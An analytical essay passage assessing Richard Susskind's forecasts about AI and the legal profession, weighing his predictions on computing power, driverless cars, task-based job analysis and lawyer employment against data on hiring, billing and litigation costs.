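The Susskinds have also made the opposite mistake of trusting a trend too much. In their 2017 lecture, they said that an average desktop computer would match the human brain's processing power by 2020, at 10^16 to 10^17 calculations per second. They based this on Moore's Law, which they took to mean that processing power doubles every two years. At that pace, power grows less than threefold in three years, so to reach even the lower figure, an average desktop would already have needed about 3.5 × 10^15 calculations per second when they spoke. The fastest graphics card for home computers that spring performed about 10^13, some 300 times fewer, so their starting point was wrong regardless of whether Moore's Law held afterwards.

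They added that by 2050 a desktop computer would have more processing power than all of humanity. If power doubles every two years, a desktop that matched one human brain in 2020 would match about 33,000 (2^15) by 2050, the population of a small town. Matching eight billion brains would take 33 doublings, or until about 2086.

Their predictions about driverless vehicles were more accurate in one respect. The 2018 paper said the industry expected commercial vehicles "in the next few years", and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. But the 2017 lecture said that most advanced economies expected driverless vehicles to dominate the roads by the mid-2020s, and in late 2026 people still do nearly all the driving.

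The historian Janet Abbate sees a similar imbalance in Susskind's 2025 book, which her review calls "aware of AI’s shortcomings and uncritical of its promise". Naughton (2026) quotes the review approvingly in *thinking about and coping with AI*. But Susskind has also been too pessimistic about chess, and he told the American Arbitration Association that generative AI came far sooner than he had expected. His record gives more reason to doubt the timing of his predictions than their general direction.

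### Which faults will last?

Driving shows why a good demonstration is little help in predicting when a system will be reliable. Daniel Susskind cites a kind of driverless car that appeared in 2005, two years after economists had called driving hard to automate, though he concedes in a footnote that the early cars had little autonomy. Waymo's public service came fifteen years later. A car meets an endless variety of unusual situations, each so rare that engineers may not see it in testing, and a mistake in any of them can kill someone. Faults in handling these situations take a long time to fix, however much companies spend.

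A fault that a computer can easily check for should disappear much sooner. Invented citations ought to be temporary, because software can look up every case in a draft and remove those that don't exist before a lawyer sees it. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because the checker has to read the judgment and understand the point at issue. Improvement on that fault depends on the models, and researchers can test for it by putting the same difficult questions to successive versions and seeing whether errors keep falling.

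Other errors come from missing information. If a client forgets to mention a second contract, a larger model won't correct the omission, although better questions from the system might. And no amount of computing can predict with certainty what a judge will consider "reasonable". Lawyers face the same uncertainty, so it doesn't give them an advantage over a machine.

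## Forecasts of professional jobs and what has happened so far

Susskind expects professionals to stay busy for some years while technology makes them more productive, and then to lose most of their traditional work. Both halves of the forecast follow from his three uses of technology. He doesn't present it as a sum, but one makes the reasoning easier to check:

hours of lawyers' work = legal problems × share taken to a lawyer × lawyer's hours per problem

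Suppose the people of a small town have 1,000 legal problems a year and take 40% of them to a lawyer, who spends ten hours on each, for a total of 4,000 hours. If automation halves the hours per problem, the same work takes 2,000 hours, though lower fees may bring in enough new clients to keep the lawyers as busy as before. Innovation can reduce the share of problems taken to lawyers, because some people get their result without one, and elimination reduces the number of problems. If that share and the number of problems also halve, the 2,000 hours fall to 500.

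Susskind expects automation to come first. He told the American Arbitration Association that AI would be "turbocharging lawyers" in the short run and would later let people and organisations do legal work for themselves. In late 2023 he was already describing clients who use AI as law firms' toughest new competitor, according to Legal IT Insider's *The market will show no loyalty to the traditional way of working*.

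### Why he thinks task counts are too low

Many forecasts of AI's effect on jobs start from the activities a machine could perform. A recent example, McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from six to sixteen million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

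Susskind objects that such counts assume the present process will stay the same. His main example is the court advocate. A machine can't give an advocate's speeches, but an online court doesn't need them. House buying might work the same way. Suppose a solicitor spends ten hours on a purchase, four on searches and drafting that software could do and six on chasing the other parties and explaining delays. A task count would show 40% of the work at risk. But if the seller, the lender and the land registry all worked from one verified record, the solicitor would have much less to chase or explain, and most of the other six hours would go too.

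So people could lose more work than a task count indicates. The count can also be too high, because cost, regulation or habit may keep people doing a task for years after a machine could do it. Susskind gives no figure for the size of these errors.

His objection is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper he wrote with Daniel, which recommends thinking about work "bottom-up in terms of tasks". A few months later, Richard Susskind called task-based thinking "deeply flawed". The paper is a reply to people who imagine a robot taking over a whole job at once, while the later essay is a reply to professionals who divide their own job into tasks, find some that look hard to automate, and feel safe. Task analysis can be useful for describing change and still be a bad reason to feel safe. Some tension remains because the paper also describes the long-run decline of professionals as other people and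 machines gradually taking over their tasks, which is close to the picture of substitution he now thinks misses the main effect.

### The forecasts in order

In *Tomorrow's Lawyers*, Susskind predicted in 2013 that the legal world would change more in twenty years than it had in the past two centuries. He kept the forecast in the 2023 edition. The twenty years end in 2033, but there is no agreed way to measure the change. The forecast is also less demanding than it sounds, because he thinks English law had changed little since the reforms of the 1870s. He offered a "modest bit of evidence" that change was accelerating, which was that he had to work much harder to revise the book this time. According to Legal Futures' *What is radical change?*, he caused more offence with a narrower prediction that most small high street firms would be unable to compete with businesses that had outside investors.

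Richard and Daniel Susskind expected professionals to be redeployed before their jobs declined in number. In their 2018 paper, based on the 2015 book, they forecast no mass unemployment in the professions in the "medium run". They identified 13 new roles, including knowledge engineer and process analyst, but doubted whether professionals would adapt well enough to fill them. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Richard told lawyers in Northern Ireland that the coming decade would be one of redeployment, not unemployment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Warning*.

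His boldest forecast followed in *The Times* in March 2025. If the leaders of most AI companies are right about the speed of progress, he wrote, "there will be little work left for traditional lawyers by 2035" (quoted in the Law Gazette). The word "traditional" leaves room for lawyers who do other kinds of work. The headline left out the condition about AI progress. LexisNexis' *Legal AI won't replace you. Poor judgement will* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells research tools to lawyers, called the claim "mostly nonsense" the same day.

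In 2026 he added that most systems would need no human supervision by the early 2030s. He also asked lawyers to plan for AGI. According to beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), the new edition is premised on the need at least to prepare for AGI in roughly the next decade. In a talk reported in Axiom's *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026), he said that leading developers had put AGI 20 to 40 years away in 2022, but many now say five to ten.

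Susskind does not think lawyers will disappear as soon as a machine can do their work. He told the American Arbitration Association that people who expect the profession to last only 18 months confuse the advance of technology with its adoption, which is "far more jagged". He expects firms to focus on productivity and profit for the next few years, and the larger change to come in the 2030s. Axiom, which supplies lawyers to companies, found organisations in which as few as 20% of the legal team used the AI tools they had been given. This did not surprise Susskind, whose research with Daniel found that only the clergy were slower than lawyers to take up technology.

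Regulation alone can determine whether new kinds of legal business spread. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, compare Arizona and Utah, which had access to the same AI and both relaxed their rules on who may own a law firm. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of businesses authorised under the new rules rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona. In Utah it fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court raised the entry requirements.

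This distinction between technical advance and adoption is sensible, but it weakens the 2035 forecast. The condition in *The Times* concerns only the speed of technical progress. By Susskind's own reasoning, AI companies could be right about that speed and lawyers could still have plenty of work in 2035 because courts, regulators and clients were slow to change.

He allows a few exceptions. According to Rose, he thinks people "might" still want the best lawyers in critical situations, and that criminal law may still involve humans because society could regard their involvement as intrinsically important. He had struggled to find an example of this kind in 2018. He does not exempt family law, which he expects systems that detect and express emotion to help administer.

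### Compete or build

Based on this forecast, Susskind advises lawyers to help build the new systems. He calls competing with them "a daft career plan". Lawyers would need to learn data science, knowledge engineering, process analysis and risk management, which he says law schools hardly teach. He expects this work to last "for some time at least" but won't promise more, because he thinks the future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to future-proof a career.

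The advice is better for an individual lawyer than for lawyers as a whole, because software that lets a few experts serve very many clients can't create enough jobs for everyone it displaces. The work of building this software is also exposed to AI. Susskind told Axiom's audience that, according to Anthropic, AI had written nearly all the code in recent versions of its Claude models. In *Tomorrow’s Lawyers* he accepts that machines will eventually take on many of the new jobs too.

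### His own test of radical change

The 2023 edition of *Tomorrow's Lawyers* also gives outsiders a way to test whether a law firm has changed radically. Susskind wrote that a firm passes when less than half its revenue comes from charging for the time of human lawyers doing traditional work. The rest would come from sources such as licensing legal content online. He said no firm in the world came close.

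Large firms show little sign of abandoning hourly billing. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than the year before, according to Curl and colleagues. Susskind had earlier forecast, in the Law Society of Scotland's *moving up the gears*, that automatic document assembly would arrive within the decade. He called it disruptive because it would reduce the hours firms could charge for, but firms adopted the software and kept charging by the hour. Garfield AI, which English regulators approved in 2025, is a better candidate for such disruption. It offers letters of demand for £2 each, a price that can cover little of a solicitor's time.

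The test measures how firms earn money, which is only loosely connected to how many lawyers society needs. A firm that earns £60 million from its lawyers' time would pass by adding £70 million in licence fees, even if it kept every lawyer. Every existing firm could also keep failing the test while clients moved to software companies, as Susskind half expects.

### Lawyer numbers and junior hiring

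So far the number of lawyers has gone up. The American Bar Association counted about 950,000 active lawyers in 1996, when *The Future of Law* appeared, and 1.32 million in 2024. In England and Wales the number of practising solicitors rose from about 68,000 to more than 160,000 over the same period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that employment of lawyers would grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034, and that employment of paralegals would hardly grow at all.

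The Bureau's projection contradicts Susskind's forecast for 2035, but it too is only a forecast. The headcounts are facts, and they are evidence against the expectation that the Web would shrink the profession. They are little help in judging his forecast for 2035, because he expected lawyers to remain busy through the 2020s.

Junior hiring is a more useful early sign, since employers can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from the largest American payroll company up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after the researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI "automates" work instead of augmenting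 it. "Automates" here means roughly what the Susskinds call substituting for workers.

Studies of graduates suggest the same. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reported that graduates in the affected subjects were settling for jobs in shops and restaurants. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thought the new research strengthened the case that AI was partly responsible, but still saw the technology industry's cutback in hiring after its earlier boom as another cause.

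In the broadest estimate, the Burning Glass Institute found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from people employers never hired, and the institute names AI only as a possible cause.

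A gap of this kind depends heavily on the trend line. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier put it at about 3 million jobs, or 8%, for a group of white-collar sectors that grew by 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019. Assuming growth of only 1.5% a year after 2019 reduces the gap to about 2 million. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak of employment in the core white-collar sectors to November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. Hardly any employer can have been using it by then, so something else, such as rising interest rates, must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

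Employment in law looks healthier than these totals. More than nine in ten Americans who finished law school in 2024 had a job ten months later, a record. Susskind said in June 2026 that law firms were already hiring fewer graduates. Even if this spreads, it would not show whether the cause was automation or innovation, because a firm that drafts faster needs fewer trainees whether or not its clients have found another way to get what they want.

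The share of problems that people take to a lawyer would be a better guide. There will be strong evidence against Susskind's forecast if systems become reliable without supervision by about 2032 and lawyers' hours on wills, uncontested divorces and simple contracts are still rising in places that let the public use those systems. England and Wales would be a good place to look, because its rules on who may own a legal business are already liberal. If progress in AI slows down instead, the forecast for 2035 won't be refuted, because its condition will not have been met.

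### More clients, fewer experts

Dana Remus and Frank Levy made the best-known early attempt to measure automation's effect on legal work. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, they used law firms' billing records to estimate that adopting all the new legal technology at once would cut lawyers' hours by 13%, or about 2.5% a year if firms spread adoption over five years. Their estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and is based on hours spent on existing tasks.

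Nick Abrahams, a lawyer at Norton Rose Fulbright, replied to the 2035 forecast in the Law Gazette. He argued that cheaper legal help would attract people who now go without, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency raises total use. This can happen, but if AI halves the hours lawyers spend on each problem, their total hours will rise only if the number of problems that reach them more than doubles. Susskind would add that people with unmet needs may go straight to the software.

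Abrahams has some evidence on that last point from his own company, Lawpath, which found little interest in a service without lawyers and succeeded by combining software with human advice. He also points out that the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by 1.4% a year since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete within five years. The legal scholar John Flood, quoted by Rose, had made a related objection to outcome-thinking, that trusted advisers "don't deliver outcomes" so much as views and unexpected ideas. Susskind usually answers that such critics confuse the means with the end. That answer is less convincing in Lawpath's case, because customers could choose the cheaper means and showed little interest in it. Rose reported that Susskind has also conceded that reducing legal work to a process without lawyers was "harder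 than expected".

In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easy ones, the remaining work demands more skill, so fewer people can do it and pay rises. If it removes the hard ones, more people can do the job and pay falls. The first happened to accounting clerks and the second to inventory clerks. Either could happen in law, depending on whether AI mostly replaces a trainee's research or a partner's advice. Susskind would probably reply that both outcomes assume somebody still needs the job done.

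Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicted in November 2026 that the number of lawyers needed for the same quantity of work "may fall sharply", leaving a smaller "expert cadre" with much more intensive training, some of it without AI (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). He worries about where the experts will come from, because junior lawyers develop judgement by reading fifty cases and having a senior colleague criticise their notes in detail.

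Sales and Susskind agree that the profession could shrink, but they disagree about supervision. Sales wants the cadre to check what AI produces, while Susskind expects such checks to become counterproductive. Firms have to choose their trainees now, before they know who is right. Training too many would waste some salaries if Susskind is right, but training too few would leave a firm short of experienced lawyers in the late 2030s if he is wrong, with no quick way to produce them.

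### The legal arms race

Curl and colleagues accept that AI could make each legal task much cheaper, but doubt that it would lower the cost of legal outcomes. They distinguish outputs, such as briefs and contracts, from outcomes, such as a resolved dispute. In a lawsuit, the outcome depends on doing better work than the other side. If both sides use AI to produce more and better work, neither gains an advantage and both have more to read.

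A textbook model of contests shows how strong this effect can be. Two companies are fighting over £100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. If a unit of work costs c pounds, each side does best to buy 25,000 ÷ c units when the other does the same, so each spends £25,000. If AI halves c, each side buys twice as much work, still spends £25,000 and still has an even chance of winning.

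The history of discovery, the stage at which American litigants must hand over relevant documents, suggests that the danger is real, although real cases also have page limits and impatient judges, and depend partly on their merits. Computers made documents easier to search but also multiplied them, and lawyers learned to demand or deliver huge quantities to wear the other side down. In a survey of Fortune 200 firms, average litigation costs per company rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too thin to prove that digitisation caused the increase. They also say the danger does not apply to work without an opponent, such as estate planning.

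The argument gives only limited reason to expect lawyers to keep their jobs, because each side in the model still spends £25,000 but need not spend it on people. If software writes the extra briefs, a lawsuit can stay just as expensive while fewer lawyers work on it. Human work would last longest where somebody has to read what the software produces, above all in court. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate that AI could increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold.

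The argument supports Susskind's view of automation. He should expect an arms race when lawyers apply better tools to an adversarial process without changing it. Several remedies that Curl and colleagues discuss, such as court-appointed neutral experts or AI arbitration when both parties choose it, would change the process. These are closer to innovation in his sense.

Litigation counts against Susskind's belief that the market will switch to whatever delivers the outcome more cheaply. A taxpayer can switch to software without anyone else's agreement, but a litigant needs the opponent to switch too. A company that wins by exhausting its opponents has no reason to agree once a dispute has begun. The parties would have to choose the cheaper process in their contract, before they know who will sue whom, or a legislature would have to impose it, as British Columbia did for small claims.
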